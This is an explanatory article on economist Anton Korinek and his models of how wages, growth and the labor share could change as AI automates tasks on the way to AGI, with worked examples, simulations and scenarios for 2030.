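# Anton Korinek on the economics of AGI, transition scenarios and AI governance

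## Who Anton Korinek is and the question he asks

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, on leave to lead research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He studies what happens to wages, growth and the distribution of income if machines can do all the work that people do, a question he thinks economists have neglected. He mostly uses small mathematical models to answer it, and bases policy proposals on them.

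Korinek studied economics and law in Vienna and ran the IT department of an Austrian investment firm before he moved to Columbia University in 2001. Joseph Stiglitz taught him macroeconomics there and won the Nobel prize that same year, Korinek recalls in Columbia Economics' *Alumni Spotlight*. Stiglitz later became his adviser and then his co-author. Korinek received his doctorate in 2007 with a dissertation on dollar borrowing in emerging markets, then taught at Maryland and Johns Hopkins and worked on financial crises and capital controls. Much of that work is based on the idea that a firm borrowing abroad does not account for the harm it does to other borrowers in a crisis, when everyone sells at once and prices fall further. Economists call harm that travels through prices a pecuniary externality. Korinek also applies this concept in his work on AI, where the price that falls is the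 wage.

He turned to AI in 2015, when he was watching the technology improve quickly and had just become a father, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). He warned his future colleagues at Virginia about the change before he joined them in 2018. He held a series of fellowships at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from 2021 to 2025, according to his CV (Korinek, 2025). From 2021 to 2024 he also led work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began in Oxford. Both roles seem to have ended. His Brookings profile, *Anton Korinek*, lists no current post there, and GovAI's *Team* page doesn't list him among its staff or affiliates. He is still a professor at Virginia, where he co-directs a research initiative.

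His connection with Anthropic began in 2025, when he joined its Economic Advisory Council. Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* that Korinek took no pay so that he could stay independent as a researcher. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining its economics team. So Korinek studies an industry he works in, and his employer has a large stake in what people believe about AI.

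In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reports concerns about such moves. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic backs, said that technology companies had stopped former academics from publishing policy papers. He named no companies, and his remarks were not about Korinek. Korinek's slides for a Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), open with a disclaimer that the views are his own and rest on research done at Virginia. Readers can check a model's algebra no matter who pays its author, but it is harder to check the choice of assumptions or of what to leave unpublished. It helps that the core of Korinek's argument was in print by 2017, before Anthropic existed. Some of his earlier research funding came from groups worried about advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund.

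### The terms

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform every task humans can. Korinek and Donghyun Suh use this definition in their model of how wages might rise and then collapse. In talks, Korinek sometimes uses the term more narrowly, for machines that can do whatever a brain can do, with robots following a few years later. The difference matters because so much work is physical. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

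A task is a single piece of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, built on a 2026 report that Korinek led, gives the example of a nurse: AI may take over some of the nurse's tasks, help with others and leave the rest unchanged. Capital is everything that people produce and then use in production, including server farms, robots and buildings. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, gives 60 percent as the starting point for the United States and stresses that a falling share need not mean falling pay, since the economy may grow enough to make up for it.

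### Labor as the bottleneck

Korinek's case for taking AGI seriously starts before the Industrial Revolution. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Korinek (2025) described land as the bottleneck in that economy. A bottleneck is an input that limits output because nobody can easily make more of it, and its owners do well. At the time, technology hardly advanced, the marginal worker earned just enough to survive, and someone with only labor to offer was nearly dispensable.

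About 250 years ago, technology began to improve by 2 or 3 percent a year, and capital replaced land as the second main ingredient of production. People could build as many machines as they liked but could not increase the number of workers as fast, so labor became the scarce input. Korinek says that, by some measures, the average worker today earns about 20 times what a worker earned at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

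AI would end the scarcity of labor. A firm that needed another worker could start another copy of a program or, later, build another robot. Capital could then produce labor, and the bottleneck would move, perhaps to energy. On this view, technology created work for people for two centuries because labor was scarce, and no economic law guarantees that it will keep doing so.

The history supports the claim that scarcity decides who gets paid, but it can't show that AI will make labor abundant, which is a forecast about engineering. Korinek's Bank of England slides list work that might stay human even after AGI, such as sport, art, religious practice and the oversight of AI itself. He has also expected AI's economic effects too soon. In April 2025 he expected AI agents to noticeably affect productivity and the labor market within twelve months, though he said he had little confidence in the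 guess. In Cole's September 2026 profile, he says "you can't really see AI anywhere yet" in the large economic statistics.

Korinek compares workers under AGI with horses. Horses once pulled ploughs and carts, and for a time a growing economy needed more of them. Then engines did the same work for less than the cost of feeding and stabling a horse, and no new occupation absorbed the horses. The comparison holds for the demand side of the labor market, because an employer who can rent a machine for less than a living wage has no reason to hire a person for the same work.

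The comparison with horses fails on two other points. Unlike horses, people own houses, land, pensions and shares, some of which would gain value in an automated economy. People can also elect governments that tax the gains and redistribute them. Neither protection is complete, because many workers own next to nothing, and voters in a country without AI companies cannot vote to tax the ones abroad. In his slides, Korinek describes the challenge to income distribution as most severe at the global level.

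### How progress can make workers poorer

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), which became a book chapter in 2019, Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether the winners from a new technology could compensate the losers. Their standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. A new technology lets the economy produce more, so in money terms the winners gain more than the losers lose. It is unclear how much of that gain would be lost in transferring money from the winners to the losers.

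Korinek and Stiglitz begin with an imaginary market in which people can buy insurance before they know whether they will be workers or inventors. People would insure against a machine that destroys their livelihood, and the lucky inventors would pay out. Compensation after the fact substitutes for this missing market, so Korinek and Stiglitz count it as a gain in efficiency, though others see it as interference. The market doesn't exist because nobody can write a contract about something not yet invented, and by the time AI was a definite enough idea to insure against, the premium would already have reflected the danger.

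That leaves taxes and transfers. If these cost nothing, technological progress can always make everyone better off, though not by itself. If taxing the winners reduces output enough, no transfer can fully compensate the workers. Korinek and Stiglitz call it rational for workers who lose out without compensation to fight the machines, as the Luddites did.

Where markets work badly, an invention can even hurt everybody. Their example is better farming around 1900. Crop prices fell, farmers went bankrupt or could not borrow the money to move to the cities, and city factories lost their rural customers. They offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

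A small model shows where the workers' loss goes. Output is

Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is capital, H is human labor and M is machine labor. Because H and M simply add up, a machine worker replaces a human one perfectly. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, and the wage equals what the last unit of labor adds. Now add one small unit of M. Output rises by exactly the wage, which the new machine earns. For everyone else,

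(H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0.

The first term is the fall in total pay for existing labor, and the second is the rise in the income of capital, which has become scarcer relative to labor. The two terms cancel, so capital gains exactly what existing labor loses.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose output is the square root of capital times labor. With 100 units of each, output is 100 and workers earn 50. Adding 21 machine workers raises output to 110 but lowers the wage, so the human workers now earn about 45.5. Capital's income rises from 50 to 55, and the owners of the machines collect the remaining 9.5. A tax that took only capital's extra 5 would more than cover the workers' loss of about 4.5.

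Such a tax does little harm in theory, because the capital already exists and its owners did nothing to earn the windfall. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that it would be hard to apply in practice, because the tax office would have to tell old capital from new investment, and taxing new investment would discourage it. Their outlook for workers is better in the long run. If people keep building ordinary capital alongside the machine labor, wages need not fall, even as the human share of income shrinks towards zero. The gains then go to the owners of whatever is in fixed supply, which a government can tax without reducing the supply.

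Korinek and his co-author expressly set politics aside, which is the weak point, because compensation can be affordable in their model and still never be paid. They do note that innovators who grow rich may use their money to resist redistribution, and may stop supporting public education once machines are clever enough.

The chapter also describes two routes to unemployment. Wages may not fall far enough, because employers pay above the market rate to encourage effort or because the market wage no longer covers the cost of living. Machines may also replace workers faster than they can find new jobs. The chapter argues that there is room for public influence over the direction of technology, since inventors choose what to invent for private profit. Korinek later developed this idea as "steering".

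An early paper by Korinek, which the chapter summarizes, goes further and treats AI systems as economic actors that earn, consume and multiply on their own account. Because they improve much faster than human biology does, they would bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people could no longer afford enough of either. The proposed remedy is to forbid people to sell their initial holdings of such resources, which would create a kind of human "reservation".

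### Guides for economists

Korinek also tests language models on economic research. *Generative AI for Economic Research* appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in December 2023, and his UVA Darden faculty page lists three updates up to August 2025. The guides sort a researcher's work into six kinds of task: finding ideas and getting feedback, background research, coding, data analysis, mathematics, and writing. In the first edition he graded each use on a scale from experimental to highly useful, but those grades are now out of date.

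AI models improved quickly at mathematics. In his San Francisco talk, Korinek described asking o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024 that reasons before it answers, to log-linearize an equation linking short-term and long-term interest rates. This tedious task involves replacing a curved relationship with a straight-line approximation. The model took 53 seconds. His co-author did not believe the result, worked through it by hand for about two and a half hours and got the same answer. Korinek also asked for code to simulate the Ramsey model, a standard model of saving and growth that is hard to solve because only one path leads to its resting point. An early version of o1 succeeded after 34 seconds of reasoning, whereas every system he had tried a year earlier had failed.

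These are one expert's trials on problems he picked himself, so they show what a model can do but not how often it goes wrong. Still, they changed his advice. Early on, economists gave a model one task at a time. By 2025 he was telling them to define whole workflows and build agents to carry them out. Agents are programs that plan several steps and use tools such as a web browser or a compiler. He recommended trying two or even three of the leading chatbots, since the best one kept changing, and said he spent about an hour a day reading to keep up. In the Columbia interview he says he routinely has AI draft sections of papers and explore alternative ways of modeling a problem. He thinks the human economist is left to choose the problem, interpret the results and exercise judgment.

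### Building a field

Korinek has spent much of his time getting other people to work on these questions. He was one of seven editors of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) and co-wrote two of its chapters, one with Avital Balwit on whose goals AI systems should serve and one with Megan Juelfs on a future with little or no work. In August 2025 he released a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of Toronto.

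Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek also edited a volume for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American research network whose working papers most economists read. It grew out of a conference at Stanford in September 2025. In their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, the editors recount telling contributors to assume that machines matching the best human minds exist, then work out what follows for their own subjects.

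The resulting volume contains sixteen papers. Pascual Restrepo finds that wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. Ben Jones argues that experiments, regulators and slow human adoption would hold back innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Every author had to accept the premise, so the volume is not evidence that such machines are coming. It is useful because it shows how much specialists disagree when they accept that premise. Microsoft helps fund the NBER program behind the volume, so industry money also reaches this research outside the AI companies.

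Korinek founded the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at the University of Virginia to focus, as he describes it, on "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI". It runs scenario-planning workshops where faculty and students from every field at the university work out how rapid AI progress would affect their own subject.

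## How wages could rise and then collapse on the way to AGI

In Korinek's model with Stiglitz, a machine worker completely replaces a human one from the start. Real automation happens piecemeal, and wages mostly rose as it spread over the past two centuries. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model that covers both cases, in which automation raises wages for a long time before further automation lowers them.

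### Tasks ranked by computation

Korinek and Suh divide human work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economic theory, for example, includes planning a lecture, recalling theories, forming sentences, reading students' faces and grading problem sets. They assume these tasks never change.

They rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each, which differs from how hard people find them. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while walking over rough ground takes a great many. A threshold marks the most complex task that machines can do at a given time, and it rises exponentially, as computing power has done. The share of tasks below it is the automation share, Φ. People can do every task. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, Φ gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. If there is a limit, the threshold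 eventually passes it and Φ equals 1, at which point machines can do every task and AGI has been reached.

Output is

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is capital, L is labor and A is the general level of technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below one, so the scarcest tasks hold output back. Extra cooks are little use to a restaurant that has run out of waiters.

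This formula applies only while labor is scarce. Firms spread capital evenly over the tasks machines can do, so each gets K/Φ, and spread workers over the rest, so each gets L/(1−Φ). A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as the first amount is larger, which means

K/L > Φ/(1−Φ).

When the condition fails, there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them go back to tasks that machines also do, where a worker produces as much as one unit of capital, and competition pulls every other wage down to the same level. Output is then A × (K + L), and a worker and a unit of capital each earn A.

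### A worked example

With 10 units of capital, 1 unit of labor, A = 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²), and the wage is Y² × (1−Φ)². We calculated the figures in the table from Korinek and Suh's formula.

| Automation share (Φ) | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.31 | 0.03 | 3.64 | 91% |
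| 0.7 | 4.66 | 0.25 | 7.19 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 10.99 | 11% |
| 10/11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11.00 | 9% |

Only the automation share changes from row to row. At first, automation puts idle capital to work, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, and past a share of about 0.7 this effect outweighs the first. Between 0.7 and 0.9, output grows by half while the wage falls by three quarters. People are still needed for a tenth of the tasks at 0.9, so workers can lose most of their gains before AGI arrives.

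Wages fall more suddenly when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. In Korinek and Suh's own illustration, with the same capital but an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. Once machines can do about 83 percent, wages fall by about 85 percent.

### The race between automation and saving

The example holds capital fixed, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it. More capital makes labor scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether saving adds capital fast enough to keep up with automation.

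In Proposition 7, Korinek and Suh work out the long-run result when human work has no upper limit and the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a steady rate. With their parameters, wages grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, when that share shrinks by 9 percent a year, which halves it about every eight years. Faster automation raises wage growth until the share is shrinking by 9 percent a year, after which capital starts to fall behind and wage growth slows. If the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages collapse to A and stay there.

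Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow but output grows faster, so the labor share must approach zero. The printed proposition gives the limit as one, which seems to be an error, since the proof in the appendix implies zero.

The 18 percent limit is the rate at which capital can grow once machines do nearly everything. By our calculation from the paper's parameters, capital grows that fast only if people save 56 percent of output. If they saved 30 percent, wages would collapse whenever the human share shrank by more than 5 percent a year. The exact thresholds therefore deserve little weight, but the idea of a speed limit doesn't depend on them.

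If machines can do every task, no amount of saving protects wages. In the model, with σ = 0.5, if people kept just 1 percent of tasks while capital grew without limit, the wage would approach 10,000 times A. If machines took over that last 1 percent, the wage would be A however much capital there was, because adding machines would no longer make labor scarcer.

### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers earning 66 percent of income, then vary only how automation proceeds.

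- **Business as usual:** the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, forever. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages nearly keep pace.
- **AGI in 20 years:** wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. Growth eventually settles at 18 percent a year.
- **AGI in 5 years:** the collapse comes after about three years, and growth takes off sooner.
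- **A burst of automation:** machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains out of reach. Wages collapse, capital catches up, and from about year 9 wages rise again.

By our calculation, the wage starts at 1.40 in these simulations and the floor is 0.50. A collapse therefore means that workers lose nearly two thirds of their pay and never get a raise afterward, while output grows enormously. The model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so that household still gets richer, but a worker with no capital would not.

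The simulations show what follows from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The 5-year and 20-year figures come from a guess by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023. The 18 percent growth partly reflects the choice of A = 0.5, which means capital in a fully automated economy produces half its own value every year.

### What changes the answer

Scarce natural resources make workers worse off. Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can produce, such as minerals, and assume it earns a tenth of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25. Each new machine has less of the resource to work with, so investment eventually stops being profitable and automation outpaces capital accumulation, even with an endless supply of human tasks.

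Automated research, by contrast, pushes wages up. If machines also produce ideas, A rises, and wages rise with it because they never fall below A. With enough automation, output and wages both grow explosively in this version of the model. Korinek and Suh think scarce resources would probably limit research and production eventually, but they have no model that combines scarcity with automated research. This is a serious gap because the two push wages in opposite directions.

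Societies may also keep some jobs for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek calls these "nostalgic jobs", and if there were enough of them, labor would stay scarce even after AGI. He doubts all of them would last. If AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people, and a robot priest might pass for a human one.

A government could also slow automation. In the 20-year simulation, a planner who cares only about wages does nothing until year 14, then holds automation to the pace at which wages grow fastest. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing. This sacrifices little output at first, but eventually almost all the output the economy could have had. Taxing the gains from automation and sharing them therefore looks better, provided governments would actually share them.

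In one extension of the model, workers differ in skill, so automation reaches them at different times. A shrinking elite can then earn ever more while everyone else's wages fall to the floor, and this could go unnoticed in average pay for years. In another extension, a technology such as the chatbot suddenly makes many tasks automatable, but firms first have to build the computing capacity. Wages fall while the new computers replace people, then recover once those workers have moved to other tasks. A fall in wages would therefore not by itself prove that labor had permanently stopped being scarce.

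### The odds Korinek gives

Korinek (2023) presented three of the scenarios to policymakers in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, published in the December issue of the IMF's magazine, leaving out the burst of automation. He gave business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in 5 years each more than a 10 percent chance. This is a weak claim, since it leaves up to 70 percent of the probability unassigned. He used these odds to argue that governments should test their policies against all three scenarios. He also listed reasons AGI might spread more slowly than the technology allows, including regulation, slow-moving organizations and shortages of chips.

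His later statements lean towards the faster scenarios. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from October 2024, still gives each of the three scenarios a probability above 10 percent but puts the fast one at three to five years. In the Complexity Science Hub interview *Leading expert Anton Korinek weighs in*, apparently from the same year, he called AGI in the cognitive sense probable within a decade and highly likely within twenty years. By April 2025 he put the fast scenario at two to five years away. The Darden School of Business quotes him as saying then that "we've reached AGI, subject to context window limits", which are limits on how much text a model can take in at once. He and Suh define AGI to include physical work, so he must have been using a different definition here. In September 2025 he told the Richmond Fed's magazine *Econ Focus* that the leading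 AI companies were probably "not too wrong" about their timelines.

In an April 2026 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, Korinek said he thought some kind of economic takeoff was quite likely within a couple of years. Later in the episode, he said he couldn't tell whether very fast growth would come in three years or ten. He was almost certain that the labor share would fall, but he left open whether wages would fall too. He hopes people will remain the bottleneck, for instance because every machine's output needs a person's approval.

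In Korinek's fast scenario from 2023, AGI arrives by the end of 2028 at the latest, and that deadline hasn't passed. But he has since also worked with slower scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which is well short of AGI.

### Does human work have an upper limit?

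Korinek argues that there is a limit to how complex a task people can perform, because the brain is a physical device with a finite capacity to process information. The evidence against a limit is that for two centuries people kept moving into more complex work as machines took over simpler work. That record can't settle the question, because even if there is a limit, the pattern would look the same until machines came close to it.

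The argument from the brain is persuasive that a limit exists, but it doesn't establish when machines will reach it. Ranking tasks by computation treats computing power as the main obstacle. In his IMF article, Korinek wrote that by many measures the leading models were already close to the brain in computational complexity. Nearly three years later, Cole still described AGI as theoretical. That suggests other obstacles matter too, perhaps training data or robots' hands, and progress on these need not match the pace of progress in computer chips.

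### New jobs, old tasks

The best-known reason for optimism about automation comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose task models Korinek and Suh build on. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that innovation also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, and that these tasks restore the demand for labor that automation removes.

Korinek and Suh reply that the new tasks are combinations of existing atomistic tasks under new job titles. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer, judging it and trying again, all of which people did long before chatbots. A machine that can do every atomistic task can also do any new combination of them.

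The reply works for an economy that has reached AGI but is weaker for the years before. Φ measures how much of the economy's work machines can do, and new products can change that even if no new elementary task appears. For example, if people spend more on things that need human judgment, the human share of work grows. Korinek and Suh rule this out by fixing the mix of tasks. So new jobs could delay the fall in wages, perhaps for a long time, without preventing it once machines can do everything.

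Korinek told *Econ Focus* that economists have spent 200 years explaining that there is no fixed amount of work, and that this makes it hard for them to take technological unemployment seriously when it has a different cause. The amount of work isn't fixed in his model either, and everyone who wants a job still has one, but the jobs pay badly.

### Fixed technology and identical workers

In the main model A never changes, so all growth comes from automation and investment. After the collapse the wage equals A, so how long wages stay low depends on how fast A grows. By our calculation, wages in the simulations would take about 52 years to return to their starting level if A grew by 2 percent a year, and 11 years if it grew by 10 percent. Wages would still fall first, unless A grew fast enough to offset the drop. But they would stay low permanently only if technology stopped improving just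 as machines became able to do all the research, which is hard to believe unless natural resources run short.

Korinek and Suh also assume that a person and a unit of capital are equally productive at every task machines can do. Much of this is only a choice of units, since making every machine twice as productive has the same effect as doubling the capital stock, which raises wages as long as some tasks still require people. But the assumption also removes comparative advantage. If machines were much better at some tasks than at others, people would move to the tasks where machines save the least labor, and could earn more than a unit of capital does.

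Restrepo (2025) has since built that possibility into his own model in *We Won't be Missed*, written for the NBER volume that Korinek co-edited. In the model, the computing power needed to replace a person differs from task to task. The list of tasks is finite and machines can eventually do all of them, so new tasks play no part. As computing power grows without limit, machines take over all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that has to expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing. Some "accessory" work, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, may stay human because it isn't worth the computing power.

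The cost of replacing a worker with computing power caps the wage. Because that cost levels off while output keeps growing, the labor share falls to zero, as it does in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Yet Restrepo finds that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as before AGI. Suppose 1 percent of them left for a zone without AI, where they would earn their old wages. If those were higher than their AGI wages, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can. He notes that the argument fails if people and machines need the same finite resource, as in Korinek's early paper, where AI systems bid up the price of land and energy.

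The two models conflict less than they seem to. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. In the worked example, the wage is 1 before any automation and 1 at the end, so workers lose nothing by that comparison either. But they do lose all the wage gains they made during automation, and today's workers are partway through that process.

Restrepo also finds that the path of wages on the way to AGI depends on whether computing power or software is the constraint. If it is computing power, machines take over each kind of work gradually and total wages never fall. If it is software, wages can drop suddenly each time a new application works, and the people whose jobs are automated last earn a large premium until then. Korinek and Suh described computing power as very scarce in 2024. That scarcity favors the gradual path while it lasts.

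## How fast the economy could grow, and why economists disagree

In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, growth settles at 18 percent a year, partly because technology never improves in their main model. Korinek has also worked on models in which technology does improve, with results ranging from a slight boost by 2030 to output that becomes infinite within years.

### Machines that build machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) distinguishes machines that reproduce themselves from machines that improve themselves. Its benchmark is the "Kaldor facts", two regularities that have held for most of the industrial era: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and workers receive a roughly constant share of output.

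Machines that can do all the work of production would break both. In the simplest case, output is

Y = A × K + B × L,

where K is capital, L is a fixed number of workers, and A and B measure how productive each is. Since machines also make machines, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. To take invented numbers, suppose A is 0.5, people reinvest 40 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, their number grows by 15 percent a year without a single new idea. What the workers produce barely changes, so the labor share falls towards zero. If A rises too, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

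Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough as people get richer to prevent explosive growth. Scarce natural resources are a bigger obstacle. If resources in fixed supply always earn 5 percent of income, growth levels off at 20 times the rate of technological progress. Progress of 1 percent a year would then bring growth of 20 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent when capital earns only a third of income. If nothing can substitute for such a resource, growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface.

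The effect on wages is less clear. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots with immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the residents, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the residents' total pay rises, although those who compete directly with the newcomers may earn less.

Wages can still fall if robots draw investment away from the equipment that people use. Suppose robot-only factories compete for capital with workshops where people work with tools. As the robots improve, investors move their money to the factories, and each worker has fewer tools. If tools earn a third of the workshops' income, wages rise only when productivity in the workshops improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

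In this framework, as long as someone can build a robot that does any job, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building, so full automation doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek therefore doubt that steering technology could keep the labor share near its present level forever, which is a problem for one of Korinek's proposals.

### Machines that do research

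The effects of automating only research are less certain. If people still produce the goods, better ideas can make them more productive, and wages can rise along with output. Growth speeds up only if machine researchers find new ideas faster than ideas become harder to find. Copies of the same researcher may also duplicate one another's work. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automated research would hasten an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself.

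Computer chips show how much harder ideas have become to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took about 8 percent more scientists each year, according to the podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026). A human workforce cannot grow that fast indefinitely, but a workforce of AI systems might, because better chips and more spending on them add researchers.

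*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, models this process with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector makes the others more productive. For example, better software can help design better chips, which run more software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computers, which do more research and raise output again.

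Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. The paper's condition covers a general network of research sectors. Our simplified version, for software, chips, other technology and the production of goods, is

f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / s + f_Y > 1.

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over, in software research (S), chip research (H), other research (A) and production (Y). Each r is the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when its research input grows by 1 percent, so r is small where ideas are hard to find. The labor share is s. The first two terms represent the technological loop, and the last two represent the economic loop.

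The sum on the left measures how much further growth results from a 1 percent increase in the economy's stock of AI labor. If it is a half, the first round of growth causes a second round half as large, then a third half as large again, and the total is twice the first round. At nine tenths, the total is ten times the first round. Above one, each round is larger than the last, so growth explodes.

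*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and two colleagues, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13 percent of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8 percent would double steady growth. The threshold is low largely because of chips. The number of scientists has grown by 8 percent a year, which implies that r_H is roughly 4 to 5, so automating one task in chip research has as much effect as automating several in production. In the full calibration, it has as much effect as automating about ten.

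### Six years or three

In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. This means growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it, since output can't actually become infinite.

Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. It leaves out bottlenecks, and they warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. The six years start when the automation happens, so they don't give a calendar date.

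Korinek gave Cole a shorter figure, saying that full automation of AI research might bring a singularity "within as little as three years". Cole doesn't report the assumptions behind it, so it deserves less weight than the six-year figure. It may be shorter because Korinek counted chip research as AI research. The six-year simulation automates only 5 percent of chip research, and the model is especially sensitive to that sector. Faster growth in computing investment would also shorten the time to a singularity.

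### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek's other large 2026 model covers a much shorter period, ending in 2030, and includes no singularity. He and his colleagues use it to examine how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy, but they don't assign probabilities to the results.

Five inputs describe AI: how many tasks it affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much productivity it adds per task, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new tasks for people appear for each task automated. Two more describe the labor market: how slowly wages adjust and how hard it is to change occupation. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). It affects electricians, nurses and builders indirectly.

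The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so tasks that AI leaves to people can limit output. The table combines results from the paper and its interactive companion, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* We calculated the last two rows, which measure income on a scale where GDP without AI is 100.

| Result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
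| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor income | 60.4 | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| Capital income | 41.2 | 47.5 | 72.6 |

In the modest scenario, AI's effect resembles that of the internet. In the substantial one, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI. In the extreme one, AI outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks and creates almost no new tasks for them. Growth reaches 15 percent a year, which Anthropic thinks would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

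Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed their answers into the model. The median answers gave a result close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme one. The survey measures what the public expects, so it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

### Where the gains go

Without AI, labor would earn 60 on the table's scale. In the extreme scenario it earns 59.8, which is about the same total but a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Investors can't add data centers and machines fast enough to meet demand by 2030, so those who already own them earn more.

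Although the total holds steady, cognitive wages end up 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, while other wages end up 34 percent above it. Other wages rise because cheaper knowledge work increases demand for whatever is needed alongside it. For example, if AI speeds up designs and permits, more construction projects can start, which increases demand for builders.

A rough calculation shows how the changes offset each other. About 62 percent of workers have cognitive jobs today. If cognitive workers and other workers started with equal pay and nobody switched between the groups, the two wage changes would raise average pay by about 6 percent. But employment falls by about 8 percent, since nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers who move into the better-paid occupations make up most of the difference.

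Tabarrok's point that pay need not fall when labor's share of income does therefore holds here for workers as a whole, but only barely, and it doesn't hold for those in cognitive jobs. The larger economy also leaves more income to redistribute. By our calculation, transferring a fifth of capital's extra income to workers would raise total labor income by about 11 percent, and capital owners would still earn far more than without AI. This assumes that the tax doesn't discourage the investment behind the growth.

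The model's favorable result for manual workers depends on its limitations. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason the model stops at 2030. They also assume that a displaced office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Such a worker would have to start at entry level, so the model understates displaced workers' losses.

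### Two papers, two answers about research

Korinek helped write both the 2030 model and the paper on explosive growth, but they differ on how much AI adds to growth by speeding up research. In the 2030 model, faster discovery adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity even in the extreme scenario, whereas it drives the growth in the other paper.

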